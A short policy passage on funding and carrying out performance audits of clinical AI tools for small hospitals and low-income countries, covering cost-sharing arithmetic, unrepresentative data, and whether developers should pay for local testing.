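Small and independent American hospitals monitor fewer of their AI tools than large hospital groups do. Joyce and colleagues warn of a growing "AI divide" unless hospitals with fewer resources get technical support. How a group of hospitals splits the cost of monitoring greatly affects its smallest members. Suppose ten hospitals together run an image reader on 300,000 scans a year and share a $90,000 audit. If they split the bill equally, a hospital with 2,000 scans pays $9,000, or $4.50 per scan. If they pay by use, the same hospital pays $600, or 30 cents per scan.

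Besides being funded, the audit must include the small hospital's patients. Price notes that developers can collect training data more easily at rich academic centres than at small rural hospitals. A registry could also draw mostly on data from rich centres, and a rural hospital might then trust a tool that doesn't work there. Angus and colleagues call for a nationally representative data infrastructure, which would reduce this risk.

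The problem is harder in low-income countries. A regulator with few staff may have to rely on an American or European approval, although that approval is little evidence of how a tool performs on local patients and equipment. Checking the tool locally requires confirmed diagnoses, which are scarce where hospitals lack scanners, laboratories and specialists. Price reports that the World Health Organization expects monitoring to need significant investment in collecting and labelling data. He is unsure how much countries can learn from each other, since their patients and care differ so much. He sees more promise in countries with centrally managed health services, which could run trials of different ways to use the same tool.

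Requiring the maker to pay for a local test before it sells a tool would protect patients, but it might keep useful tools out of countries where sales are small. A $90,000 test could cost more than a clinic network would pay for the software. Donors or international agencies could fund one test for a whole region and publish the result, since every clinic there with similar patients could use it. The case for making the company pay is stronger if it used the region's health data to build its product. Leo XIV asks that such knowledge become a common good instead of an instrument of dominance, and asking the company to show whether its tool works for the people who supplied the data is a modest request.
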